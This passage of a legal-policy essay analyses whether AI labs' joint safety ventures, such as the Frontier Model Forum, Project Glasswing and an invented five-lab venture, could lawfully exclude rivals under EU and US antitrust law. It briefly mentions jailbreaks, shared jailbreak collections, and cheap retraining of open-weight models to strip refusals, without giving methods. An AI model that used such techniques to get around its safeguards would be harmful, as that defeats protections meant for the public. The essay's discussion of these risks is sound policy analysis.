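The Commission was less willing to let the members of SWIFT, a cooperative of banks, decide whom to admit. SWIFT describes its main service as secure, standardized messaging that financial institutions use to make international payments. In the 1990s, it refused to admit La Poste, the French post office, which also offered financial services, and La Poste complained.

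The Commission's preliminary view was that SWIFT had abused a dominant position by applying unjustified admission criteria. No other network connected banks worldwide, so a company that SWIFT turned away could not realistically compete in international transfers. In 1997 SWIFT undertook to admit any institution that met the criteria for joining domestic payment systems set by the European Monetary Institute, the forerunner of the European Central Bank. The Commission then suspended the case, so neither it nor a court made a final finding that SWIFT had broken the law.

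The undertaking allowed SWIFT to have admission criteria, but not ones chosen by the banks that would compete with the applicant. Rival labs could similarly adopt security requirements written by a public body instead of choosing their own.

### Visa and the owner of Discover

Discover's owner did better in Europe than in the United States, where an appeals court let Visa exclude it in 1994. By 1999 Discover belonged to Morgan Stanley, which opened a bank in Britain and began issuing MasterCard cards there. Morgan Stanley also wanted to become an acquirer, a company that lets shops accept card payments. In March 2000 Visa told Morgan Stanley that it was not eligible for membership. Visa's rules barred any applicant that its board considered a competitor.

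Morgan Stanley complained to the Commission and sued in London. Visa admitted the bank in September 2006 as part of a settlement, but the Commission continued the case and fined Visa €10.2 million the following year. The Commission objected to how Visa had applied its rule to Morgan Stanley, not to the rule itself.

Shops in Britain wanted a single acquirer for both Visa and MasterCard, so Morgan Stanley couldn't win their MasterCard business without Visa membership. The Commission found that a few companies had most of the market, that there was scope for more competition, and that an experienced newcomer could have improved prices and quality. It did not say that existing competition among acquirers was ineffective. This is a fairly low standard for proving harm, and labs in a concentrated market would have trouble avoiding such a finding if they excluded a rival.

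Visa challenged the fine in the General Court of the European Union and lost (*Judgment of the General Court*, 2011). It argued that Morgan Stanley could have entered the market by using an existing member bank as a front. The court said such a route counts only if it is a "real concrete possibility." Most of the companies that had used it were already acquirers. The only newcomers were payment processors with close ties to the bank that fronted for them, whereas Morgan Stanley competed with Visa's members in other markets. The court also accepted that the arrangement would have been more complicated and expensive than membership.

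A safety venture could face the same difficulty if it told a rejected lab to get its tests through a member, since the member might not want to help a competitor. The lab would also not need to prove firm plans to enter a market. *The General Court upholds the fine of €10.2 million imposed on Visa* (2011), a press release from the General Court of the European Union, explains that a company's ability to enter matters more than its intention.

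### Visa's fear of free riding

Visa told the Commission that Morgan Stanley would use confidential information from Visa to help Discover. The Commission asked whether keeping Morgan Stanley out was necessary for the Visa network to function, and whether Visa had treated other companies the same way.

Visa had not consistently applied its rule against admitting competitors. Citigroup was a member even though it owned Diners Club, whose cards people could use in around 200 countries, while Discover operated almost entirely in the United States. Several shareholders of JCB, a Japanese card network that competed with Visa in Europe, were members too. Visa replied that Citigroup had invested in its network for years before the rule existed. The Commission pointed out that no new applicant could meet that standard.

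The Commission also examined the information that Visa wanted to protect. Morgan Stanley would have received much of it anyway if it had entered through another bank, which Visa said it would have allowed. Some was already standard in the industry, and some concerned only Europe, where Discover did not operate and was unlikely to start. Visa's plans for new products were more sensitive, but Visa could have excluded Morgan Stanley from discussions about them. MasterCard had admitted Morgan Stanley in Britain in 1999 under a confidentiality agreement, with no sign of harm to its network. Visa had long insisted that confidentiality terms could not work, but its settlement contained them.

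This is strong evidence against Visa's defense, but no court has reviewed it, because Visa did not repeat the defense on appeal. The Commission's reasoning also depended on Discover's absence from Europe, and the Commission left open whether MasterCard might have had good reasons to refuse Morgan Stanley in the United States and Canada. A safety venture would have a better case than Visa had if it refused the owner of a rival testing service active in the same market.

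Some safety information is also more dangerous to share than a card network's business plans. A member that learned how to get around another lab's safeguards could do damage that a later lawsuit would not repair. The venture would still have to explain why it trusted its existing members, but not the applicant, with the information. It could require strong security from every member, or let the new member use the tests without seeing reports of unfixed flaws.

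To meet the first condition for an exemption, Visa had to show that excluding Morgan Stanley produced benefits. The Commission accepted that the Visa network as a whole produced benefits, but this was not enough. Likewise, labs that refused an applicant would need to show not just that their joint research was valuable, but how admitting the applicant would have made it worse, as the Commission thought unlimited membership would have done to X/Open's work.

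A complaint can also end a project instead of opening it to rivals. The Commission investigated the European Payments Council, a banking group, because it feared the council's planned standard for online payments would exclude companies with no link to a bank. The council stopped work on the standard, the company withdrew its complaint, and the Commission closed the case, according to CMS's *EC Commission closes investigation of EPC but continues monitoring online payments market*.

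### Bronner and Android Auto

If a venture were dominant, a rejected lab could also use Article 102. The stricter rule on compelled access under that article comes from the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, in *Bronner* (1998). Oscar Bronner published a small Austrian newspaper and wanted to pay to use the home-delivery network of Mediaprint, a much larger competitor. The Court said that Mediaprint would have to agree only if all of the following were true:

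- Refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from Bronner in the newspaper market.
- Mediaprint had no objective justification for refusing.
- The delivery network was indispensable to Bronner's business, with no actual or potential substitute.

Bronner could sell papers by post and in shops and kiosks, even if these were less convenient. He would at least have had to show that a second delivery network was not viable for papers with a circulation comparable to Mediaprint's, not just that his own paper sold too few copies to support one. By the same standard, a small lab that could not afford its own tests would have to show that a developer as large as the venture's members could not viably produce them either.

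In February 2025 the Court limited this rule in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused to make the energy company Enel's app for finding and booking charging stations work with Android Auto, and the Italian competition authority fined Google about €100 million. The Court held that an app maker need not prove that a platform is indispensable if the dominant firm developed it for other companies to use as well as for its own business. Refusing access can then be an abuse even if access would only make the app more attractive to consumers.

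Google could still refuse if access would endanger the security or integrity of the platform, or was technically impossible for some other reason. If the only obstacle was missing software, Google had to write it within a reasonable time and could charge an appropriate price. A year later, a US court took nearly the opposite view in *AliveCor*, saying that a rival has no right to whatever would help it compete best. Maurer and Scotchmer had already described US and European law as diverging after *Trinko*, because the Commission then used the essential-facilities doctrine successfully against Microsoft.

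No European court has decided which rule applies to a jointly built safety resource. If the labs built it only to test their own models, *Bronner* seems to fit better, because they would have invested in it for their own businesses. If they sold tests to outside developers and refused one of them, the refusal would look more like Google's. A venture that admits new members but serves nobody else is harder to classify. A rejected lab could argue that the venture was built for many separate companies, and the members could answer that they all own it. The distinction gives labs that want to avoid the looser rule a reason to keep outsiders away from the start.

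The lab might not need to win this argument, however, because *Bronner* and the Android Auto case concern refusals by a dominant firm. Article 101 covers an agreement among labs to exclude a competitor, even if those labs are not dominant. In the Visa case, the Commission applied Article 101 and did not rely on the *Bronner* conditions. But it also found that the refusal had kept Morgan Stanley out of the whole British acquiring market, so the case gives little guidance on a refusal that only puts a lab at a disadvantage.

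### The 2023 rules on joint research

In 2023 the Commission revised its rules on cooperation between competitors, including a regulation that automatically exempts many joint research agreements from Article 101. Competitors qualify only if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25%. The leading labs would probably exceed that limit if the market were advanced AI models. Their agreement would not be presumed illegal, but they would have to justify it under the four general conditions.

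The regulation generally requires that every party have full access to the final results, for both further research and commercial use. It gives outsiders no such right. But the Commission can withdraw the exemption if an agreement substantially restricts outsiders' scope to do research because there is little research capacity elsewhere, or substantially restricts their access to the market. This power addresses Baxter's worry about ventures that leave outsiders unable to form their own.

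Under the Commission's accompanying guidelines, joint research is most likely to shut out competitors when a participant has significant market power over a key technology and the parties keep the results to themselves. Groups that set standards are expected to be more open. Such a group normally avoids competition problems if anyone affected can take part, its procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and outsiders can get the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A smaller group may be acceptable, for instance if it needs to work quickly and consults those left out at the main stages. As under the American statute, much could therefore depend on whether labs were doing research or setting a standard.

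These rules do not deal specifically with AI safety. The EU's antitrust chief has said that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. That view is not encouraging for a venture that brings the leading labs together. In the same article, a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

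## The Frontier Model Forum and Project Glasswing

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit through which six large companies exchange warnings about dangers in AI models. Project Glasswing is a program in which Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. Both left out competitors of the participating companies, but US antitrust law may treat them quite differently.

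### Who belongs to the Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Forum in July 2023. In their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they said the Forum would use their expertise "to benefit the entire AI ecosystem." Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's director listed these six members in June 2026 in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026). Just Security listed the same six in August and noted that the members did not include SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, or any startups or smaller companies. No other company appears to have joined since.

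According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, an applicant has to meet three criteria:

1. It must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
2. It must have a safety record. This means publicly acknowledging the risks of frontier models, publishing guidelines for dealing with them, having a review process that can delay or stop a release, and supporting outside research and testing.
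3. It must take part in the Forum's activities and help fund its safety work for at least three years.

The first criterion is less strict than it sounds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer half a year behind the leaders could therefore qualify. Meserole told Congress that the leading foreign models were about four to six months behind the American ones, so capability alone would not keep out the companies that make them. Capability probably doesn't explain SpaceXAI's absence either, though SpaceXAI and the startups may never have applied.

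The criteria do not specify who votes on an applicant or whether a company that meets all three has a right to join. The members fund the Forum through fees and their representatives make up its operating board, so they very probably make the final decision. They also have some discretion, because the Forum looks for "a willingness to contribute" to its mission, which is hard to measure.

### What the members share

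In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out what it should cover, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes three kinds of information. The first is flaws in the models, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). The second is threats, including who is trying to break into the models and how. The third is signs that a model could help someone cause large-scale harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

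Sharing among Frontier Model Forum members is voluntary. In February 2026 the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

The Frontier Model Forum has published more general material for the public, including papers on how to test models for dangerous capabilities, use outside assessors and manage cyber risks. Meserole says it has also allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations.

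So a small developer can read how the members think it should test its model, but it may not hear about a new jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Hovenkamp would scrutinize exclusion from such warnings more closely than exclusion from joint work on tests. The members have a good reason not to publish jailbreaks, since attackers could use them, but this doesn't explain why a small developer couldn't receive them in confidence.

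### What antitrust advice has kept the members from discussing

Meserole testified at a House subcommittee hearing on June 4, 2026, that antitrust concerns had made the Forum cautious about discussing how to identify distillation and had kept it from discussing how to counter it. According to Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, a congressman had asked what the United States should do to avoid a world that depends on cheap Chinese open-weight models. Meserole answered that companies could probably do a lot to counter distillation, but that each had only part of the information needed.

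Two months earlier, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) had reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. The two descriptions are compatible. If one company warns the others about a suspicious account, each can still decide for itself what to do, whereas an agreement among them to cut off the same customer would be a concerted refusal to deal. The Forum's lawyers may well have had this difference in mind, although Meserole did not explain their reasoning.

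In his written testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law. At least one member, OpenAI, seems less worried about some kinds of cooperation. In September, its policy chief said it saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, Deccan Chronicle reported. That same week, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they are challenging an alleged agreement to slow AI development, not the exclusion of a competitor.

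Meserole was talking about what the members may say to one another. He did not say that antitrust advice had affected whom they admit.

### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic feared that attackers would soon have similar tools and wanted defenders to fix the flaws first.

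Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and all were to use the model for defensive work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (small pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. The partners would share information and best practices as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

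Access widened over the following six months:

| Date in 2026 | Who could use a model of this class |
|---|---|
| April 7 | The 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organizations |
| June 2 | About 150 more organizations, once they met Anthropic's security requirements |
| June 9 | The general public, with safeguards that restricted some uses |
| October 6 | Security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access, with fewer restrictions |

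The June 9 model was Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. The US government put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls for 18 days, according to Just Security. The October program moved the existing Glasswing members into one of its three levels.

An outside company therefore waited about nine weeks for a model of the same class. A security firm that needed the abilities Anthropic restricted in Fable 5 may have waited much longer, unless it qualified for an earlier version of the October program.

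### Singh's argument that Glasswing could be a boycott

Soon after the launch, Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that Glasswing risked violating section 1 of the Sherman Act. Singh considers Glasswing clearly a joint activity because the partners belong to an exclusive group and share what they learn. If they also decided together to deny outsiders access to the model and the best practices, that decision could be a concerted refusal to deal and possibly illegal per se.

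Singh's two main examples are Google and the security company CrowdStrike. Google can use Mythos to secure products such as its browser, while many makers of competing products can't. When a similar model reaches the public, the competitors' software may be easier to attack, and Google will have an advantage. CrowdStrike is a partner, but smaller security firms are not. Singh adds that Meta, Oracle and OpenAI were missing from the group, and that it was unclear how anyone had decided which companies ran critical infrastructure.

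The browser example is the weaker of the two. Apple and Microsoft also make browsers, and both were launch partners. Mozilla published an account in March 2026 of how Anthropic's security researchers helped it strengthen its Firefox browser. The remaining browser makers are small, and many build on Chromium, the open-source code behind Google's browser, so they would benefit from many of Google's fixes.

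The smaller security firms have a better complaint, because they sell services that Mythos can help perform. One is penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and Anthropic expected its partners to use the model for such work. Limiting the partners to defensive work does little to protect CrowdStrike's competitors, since defensive work is CrowdStrike's business. Limiting them to their own systems would help more, but they would still learn things useful for their customers.

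How much the smaller firms lost depends on how much better Mythos was than the models they could get elsewhere. At the June hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner said that some of the world's largest financial institutions had used Mythos to find thousands of flaws they hadn't known about. Meserole, whose organization Anthropic and OpenAI help fund, thought the model was roughly on trend. It scored 93% on a software engineering test, compared with about 80% for other leading models and the top score of 87% that researchers had forecast for early 2026. By the end of April, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also broken through a complex simulated network built by the UK AI Security Institute. So a good substitute may have existed within weeks, though OpenAI had its own vetting program for people who wanted to use its models for security work.

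Singh also worries that security could be a pretext. In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2 as possibly too dangerous, but the large-scale harm it feared did not follow the model's release. The comparison with Mythos is weak because Mythos found real flaws that software maintainers then fixed. But a company can still use a real danger as an excuse to restrict access for longer, or to a smaller group, than the danger justifies.

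As a remedy, Singh suggests that the companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The Department could look at how long the exclusivity should last, whether partners were using the model to improve their commercial products, and whether the group's best practices might become an industry standard that shut others out. These are sensible questions even if Glasswing is lawful. An ordinary review might well have ended after Fable 5 came out, so the Department would have had to answer quickly, as it did for makers of medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

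### Who chose the partners?

The legal risk depends heavily on whether Anthropic chose the recipients alone. Its announcements suggest that it did. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that each new organization would have to meet "our security requirements," and that they all had code on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

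If Anthropic made these decisions alone, it was one company choosing who could have its own product, and the lenient single-firm rule would govern the refusal. *Aspen Skiing* would not help an excluded security firm, because Anthropic had never sold it Mythos and then stopped. The firm would also have to show that Anthropic had a monopoly or threatened to get one, although OpenAI and Google sell competing models.

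Section 1 would still apply to Anthropic's contracts with its partners, since those are agreements. But they are ordinary contracts between a supplier and its customers, and under *American Express* a plaintiff challenging their terms would have to define a market and prove harm in it. Google is a harder case because it receives Mythos and also competes with Anthropic as a developer.

The stricter rule for groups would apply if the partners helped decide whom to leave out. Anthropic wrote that it expanded the project after weeks of "close collaboration" with its partners, the security industry, software maintainers and the US government. That could mean the partners commented on candidates, or only that they explained how they were using the model. If it sued, the excluded firm would look for more specific evidence, such as an email in which a partner asked Anthropic to keep a competitor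 out. Even with that evidence, the firm would need to meet the *Northwest* threshold for a court to condemn the exclusion per se. The partners include some of the world's most powerful companies, but the firm might struggle to show that it could not compete if it went a few months without Mythos.

The partners' exchange of best practices is a joint activity, regardless of who chose the partners. If they promised one another to keep those practices from outsiders, section 1 would cover that promise. Anthropic's commitment to publish what it learned reduces the harm, much as early publication did in the *X/Open* decision.

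The government could also choose which companies get access. At the June hearing, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticized a new executive order on AI, warning that companies in good standing with the administration could get the best security tools while others remained exposed. An excluded company would find the government's choice much harder to challenge under antitrust law than a choice made by private companies.

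Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for this kind of work. If the participating companies controlled that body, the legal risk could increase, because they would be making its admission decisions jointly. The risk would be lower if the decision-makers had no stake in the market.

### Why the Forum is closer to the Associated Press

The Forum's decisions count as joint action by its members, who compete with one another, all signed the same agreement, and oversee the organization through their representatives. Under *American Needle*, its status as a nonprofit corporation does not change this. The Forum also works much as AP did. AP members supplied news from their own territories and received the other members' news in return. Forum members can do the same with information about their own models. A developer outside the group has no right to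 that information.

AP's by-laws openly treated applicants worse if they competed with a member, so Black could condemn the by-laws on their face. The Forum's criteria, by contrast, don't mention competition and are the same for every applicant. An excluded developer would have to show that the members had used the criteria to protect themselves from competition, for example that they rejected it for a weak safety record after admitting a company with a similar one.

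AP's members also had to hand over their local news and could not give it to outsiders, whereas the Forum's members share voluntarily. If they are also free to warn outsiders, a startup could get the same warning directly from Google or Anthropic, and exclusion might do it little harm. A promise to tell only other members would be closer to AP's exclusivity rule. The courts objected to that rule only while AP's membership was closed.

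The Forum's closed membership probably does limited harm today, because the members' caution about antitrust law limits what they share and therefore what an outsider loses. If Congress passed the bill of July 2026 and the members began to share much more, an excluded developer would lose more and have a stronger antitrust claim.

It would also matter whether the developer could get warnings elsewhere. Singh points to plans for an information-sharing center for AI security under the Department of Homeland Security, which could give outsiders a second source, as United Press did for newspapers without AP. Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels, including the Forum's, than create new ones. That may well be faster, but it would make the Forum's admission decisions more important.

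## Could a safety research venture exclude smaller, open-weight or foreign developers?

The Frontier Model Forum's members share so little that a developer outside it may not lose much. A venture with a large research budget would be a harder case. Suppose five leading AI labs set one up. (The venture and all figures about it and its applicants are invented.) The five earn 80% of American revenue from frontier models. They spend $100 million a year on joint safety research for three years, or $60 million each. The venture has no written admission criteria. An applicant needs the votes of three members, and the members have rejected all four applicants so far: a startup, a company that releases its models' weights, a French lab and a Chinese one.

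The vote counts against the members, because all five compete with every applicant. But a poor admission procedure is not illegal in itself. A rejected lab would usually have to show that the rejection harmed competition, and whether it did depends mostly on what the venture produces.

### Papers, private techniques or a certificate

If the venture publishes everything it learns within 60 days, a rejected lab has no say in what the members study and reads the results up to two months late. Customers are unlikely to pay more for AI as a result, so the lab would probably lose at the first step of the rule of reason. The European Commission let X/Open's members vote on applicants partly because the group published its work. The members' case would be weaker if their papers described a method but left out the software needed to use it.

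Suppose the members keep their techniques to themselves, including one that stops a model from helping with dangerous requests without making it refuse harmless ones. Customers like models that behave this way. A rejected lab has to develop its own version of the technique or do without.

The lab would first point to the *Northwest* threshold. An 80% share looks like market power, and adding up the shares of five labs is more convincing than adding up those of 6,000 Visa members. The five would answer that they still compete with one another on price. But the threshold matters less here than it did in *Northwest*, because the NCRPA would guarantee the venture rule-of-reason treatment even if it had market power.

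The lab's higher costs then matter only if customers end up worse off. Suppose a decent substitute for the venture's research costs $15 million a year. A lab with $3 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of it and hardly change its prices. A lab with $150 million would spend 10%, but it may be too small to have held down the members' prices. Excluding a lab between the two is riskiest for the members, if it is big enough that they cut prices to compete with it but too small to afford to repeat their research.

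The venture's share of research matters too. If the world spends $500 million a year on comparable safety research, the venture accounts for 20%, the top of the range Baxter thought unlikely to do harm. If only people with access to unreleased frontier models can do comparable work, its share could be close to 100%.

The risk is highest if the venture certifies models that pass its tests. If banks and hospitals then stopped buying uncertified models, a lab that couldn't get its model tested might have few customers even if the model were safe. The members would control something rivals need, which is the other way to meet the *Northwest* threshold. The NCRPA might not help them, because a court could decide that they were setting a standard without the open procedures that Congress requires.

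Even then, the per se rule might not apply. In *F.T.C. v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court said it had generally limited that rule to powerful firms that boycott suppliers or customers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor. Refusing to sell AI to hospitals that also buy uncertified models would fit that description, but declining to test a rival's model does not quite fit it.

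The lab might well win without the per se rule. In the Indiana case, a group of fewer than 100 dentists agreed not to send x-rays to insurers with patients' claims. The insurers wanted the x-rays to check whether a cheaper treatment would do. The Federal Trade Commission had not defined a market or measured the group's power in it. The U.S. Supreme Court still upheld the Commission's order, because in two areas where the group had most of the dentists, insurers had for years been unable to get x-rays sent with claims. The Court did not require proof that anyone had paid more for treatment.

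An excluded lab could try to prove harm in a similar way, with evidence that hospitals wanted its model but would not buy it without a certificate. The comparison isn't exact, because the dentists withheld a service from their own customers and the labs in the venture would withhold one from a competitor.

A government requirement to have the certificate might not protect the members either. The dentists claimed that Indiana's policy supported them, but the Court found no good basis for this. It added that competitors who carry out a state's policy are immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises them. For the members to be immune, a state that required the certificate would therefore probably also have to review the venture's refusals. If the requirement were federal, *Silver* suggests that a court would excuse a refusal only as far as it was necessary to achieve the federal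 law's aims.

The members could avoid most of this risk by testing any model whose developer pays and by letting independent experts design the tests. They would then have a much better case for keeping the rest of the venture closed.

### When safety counts as a justification

The members would probably say that they turned the applicants away for safety reasons. An engineering society made a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Its code of ethics barred members from quoting a price until the client had chosen an engineer. The society said that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public.

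The argument had some basis. According to the Court's opinion, engineering fees were about 5% of construction costs, but the engineers' work determined 50% to 80% of a building's cost. A client who saved a little on the fee could lose far more on the building. The trial judge made no finding on whether competition had led to dangerous work, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that none was needed. The Court called the society's objection to competition itself "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and made no exception for work that affects public safety.

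The Indiana dentists argued that x-rays alone could mislead insurers into refusing to pay for treatment that patients needed, though one of the group's founders had told colleagues in 1974 that "the name of the game is money." The Court unanimously rejected this argument too. It said the dentists could not decide what information their customers needed, even if the x-rays turned out to be useless. It also noted that the dentists had produced no evidence of harm to any patient.

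So the members could not defend a rejection by saying that the applicant's models are too dangerous to sell, or that another strong competitor would speed up the race to build more capable AI and make every lab cut corners. Many people in AI safety take the second concern seriously, but as a legal defense it is very close to the engineers' argument.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, sees some merit in treating frontier AI differently, because its risks are catastrophic, widely spread and borne largely by people who are not party to any transaction. A court might therefore be more lenient towards labs that agree to pause development when a model fails a safety test. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer, so the main difference is scale. Felstead doubts that a lab's lawyers would want to rely on this argument for leniency,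 since the lab could face years of litigation with private plaintiffs and with states that need not follow federal enforcement policy.

The argument is weaker still when labs use it to exclude a rival. A pause might at least reduce the danger, but withholding safety techniques from a careless lab probably leaves its models more dangerous.

The members have a better argument if they can show that exclusion makes the research possible. The 1978 opinion traced the rule of reason to *Mitchel v. Reynolds*, a 1711 English case about a baker who sold his business and promised not to compete with the buyer nearby for a limited time. The promise temporarily reduced competition, but few people would pay much for a bakery if the seller could reopen next door. Enforcing such promises therefore made businesses easier to sell and gave people more reason to build them.

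Secrecy can do the same for research. A lab that has found an unfixed flaw in its own model will tell the other members only if it trusts them to keep quiet. If it expects a newcomer to leak, it may say nothing, and the venture will fix fewer flaws. In the Indiana case, the Court gave greater efficiency and the provision of goods and services as examples of benefits that can justify a restriction. More safety research that leads to better products is such a benefit. How the members explain a refusal therefore matters a great deal:

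| Reason for refusing an applicant | How a court would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| "Its models are too dangerous to be on the market." | Reject it, because customers and lawmakers should decide that |
| "More competition would make us all less careful." | Reject it as an attack on competition itself |
| "It failed our audit of how labs store confidential reports." | Accept it if every member has to pass the same audit |
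| "We would stop reporting flaws if it could read the reports." | Accept it if the evidence supports it and milder safeguards would not work |

Members could give the fourth reason when their real reason is the second. Evidence from before the dispute would help a court tell the difference. For example, their fear would be credible if they had reported fewer flaws after an earlier leak. The reason must also match what they are withholding. The need to protect flaw reports is a good reason not to show them to an applicant, but it does not explain a refusal to test the applicant's model.

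### Smaller developers

If the members replaced their vote with three thresholds, they might require an applicant to have at least $1 billion in annual revenue, at least 1,000 employees and a model that took at least 10^26 calculations to train. A startup with $150 million in revenue, 200 employees and a model trained with fewer calculations would fail all three. Under *Realty Multi-List*, each criterion would need a legitimate purpose and could be no broader than that purpose requires.

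A minimum number of employees is the hardest membership requirement to defend, because a company's size doesn't determine whether it has excellent safety researchers to spare. If the members want people to do the work, they could require each lab to contribute a certain number of qualified researchers.

The revenue threshold has a better explanation, since members share the costs. Six equal members would each pay about $16.7 million a year, which is 11% of the startup's revenue and may well be more than it can afford. But revenue is a poor measure of what a lab can pay, because investors often give AI startups far more than they earn from customers. The venture could instead ask each applicant to pay its share. The European Commission did accept X/Open's expectation that members would have $500 million in revenue, but X/Open could make exceptions and published its results.

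The compute threshold is closest to the venture's purpose. A lab that has never trained a very large model may have nothing suitable to test and may know little about dangers that appear only in such models. But developers can get similar abilities with less compute, for example by distilling a larger model. Just Security reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. A threshold based on what a model can do, like the Forum's, would fit the venture's purpose better.

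A compute threshold also keeps out the labs that could gain the most from joining. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead suggests that labs share computing power for safety work, partly so that smaller labs don't neglect safety for lack of resources. The members have no general duty to help the startup, but they would struggle to argue that their threshold makes AI safer.

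Ability to contribute is a better test for membership than size, open weights or nationality. A startup might lend the venture two experts on deceptive behavior in models, or provide detailed records of its own models' failures. If it can't offer people, useful information or money, the members have a good reason to refuse it. They may also worry that 40 members could never agree, but they could address that by giving small labs the results without a vote.

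On these facts, the members could probably refuse to admit the startup to a venture that publishes its work or keeps its techniques private. The main reason is that one very small competitor makes little difference to customers. But a court might consider everyone the thresholds exclude, and the labs outside the venture together have 20% of the market. If the venture issues a certificate that customers demand, it would probably have to test the startup's model on fair terms.

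The startup would have a much stronger case if the members had set the threshold at $1 billion just as their fastest-growing rival reached $900 million. The startup would also benefit from showing that its low prices had forced members to cut theirs. The venture could more safely refuse to test the startup's model if another tester offered a certificate that customers accepted just as readily.

### Open-weight developers

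The second applicant has skilled researchers and can pay a full share. The members rejected it because it lets anyone download its models.

Their security concern is serious. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has argued that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor requests and block dangerous ones. Just Security points out that this doesn't work once someone has downloaded the model, and that the user can cheaply retrain it to answer requests it would have refused.

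These facts show that open-weight models carry extra risks, but not that their developers should be kept out of safety research. If the members mean that nobody should sell such models, they are making the engineers' argument. A developer that can't monitor how people use its models also has a greater need for techniques that are hard to remove.

The members could argue instead that open weights would expose the venture's secrets. Suppose they find a way to remove information about producing nerve agents from a model. If the open-weight developer released a model that used the technique, attackers could experiment on their own copies for as long as they liked. They might learn how to undo the technique, and then use what they learned against the members' models. This concern is legitimate, though its seriousness would depend on the technique.

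The developer could reply that the venture should regulate how members handle confidential findings, not how they release their models. A lab can publish its weights without revealing the flaw reports it holds, and a closed lab can leak those reports just as easily. The members could require every lab to store the reports securely and limit who reads them. They could also list a few fragile techniques that no member may use in models whose weights it releases.

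A broader promise not to release weights at all would be much riskier. It would restrict what members sell outside the venture, and the NCRPA generally does not protect such restrictions. A court might treat the promise as an agreement to limit output.

A ban on open-weight developers would also look suspicious if members released weights themselves, as some companies in the Frontier Model Forum do. Meta has released the weights of its Llama models and Google those of its Gemma models, and Axios reports that OpenAI has an open model too. If the invented venture included companies like these, the rejected developer could compare itself to Discover's owner, which Visa refused membership in Europe while Citigroup, the owner of Diners Club, was a member.

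The developer might also use the members' lobbying as evidence. Axios reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that closed-model labs stood to benefit from more scrutiny of those models. Critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said such scrutiny could entrench the largest companies. Antitrust law generally protects lobbying, but a court could still consider it when deciding why the labs had voted no. OpenAI could answer that it has not opposed openness in general. Its spokesperson told Axios that progress by Chinese open-weight models was not an argument against openness.

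Revenue is also a poor measure of how much competition these developers provide, because people who download a free model and run it themselves pay the developer nothing. The members' share of AI use may therefore be much smaller than their 80% share of revenue. Competition from free models suggests that the members have less market power, but it also gives them a stronger motive to exclude the developers of those models, since a good free model limits what the members can charge.

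A safety certificate raises a separate problem, because the venture might use a fair test that open-weight models tend to fail. For example, it could check whether a model still refuses to help make a biological weapon after someone has spent $1,000 retraining it. If independent experts considered this test sensible, the venture could report that a model had failed. It would have more trouble justifying refusing to test open-weight models at all, because some might pass and customers may want to know which.

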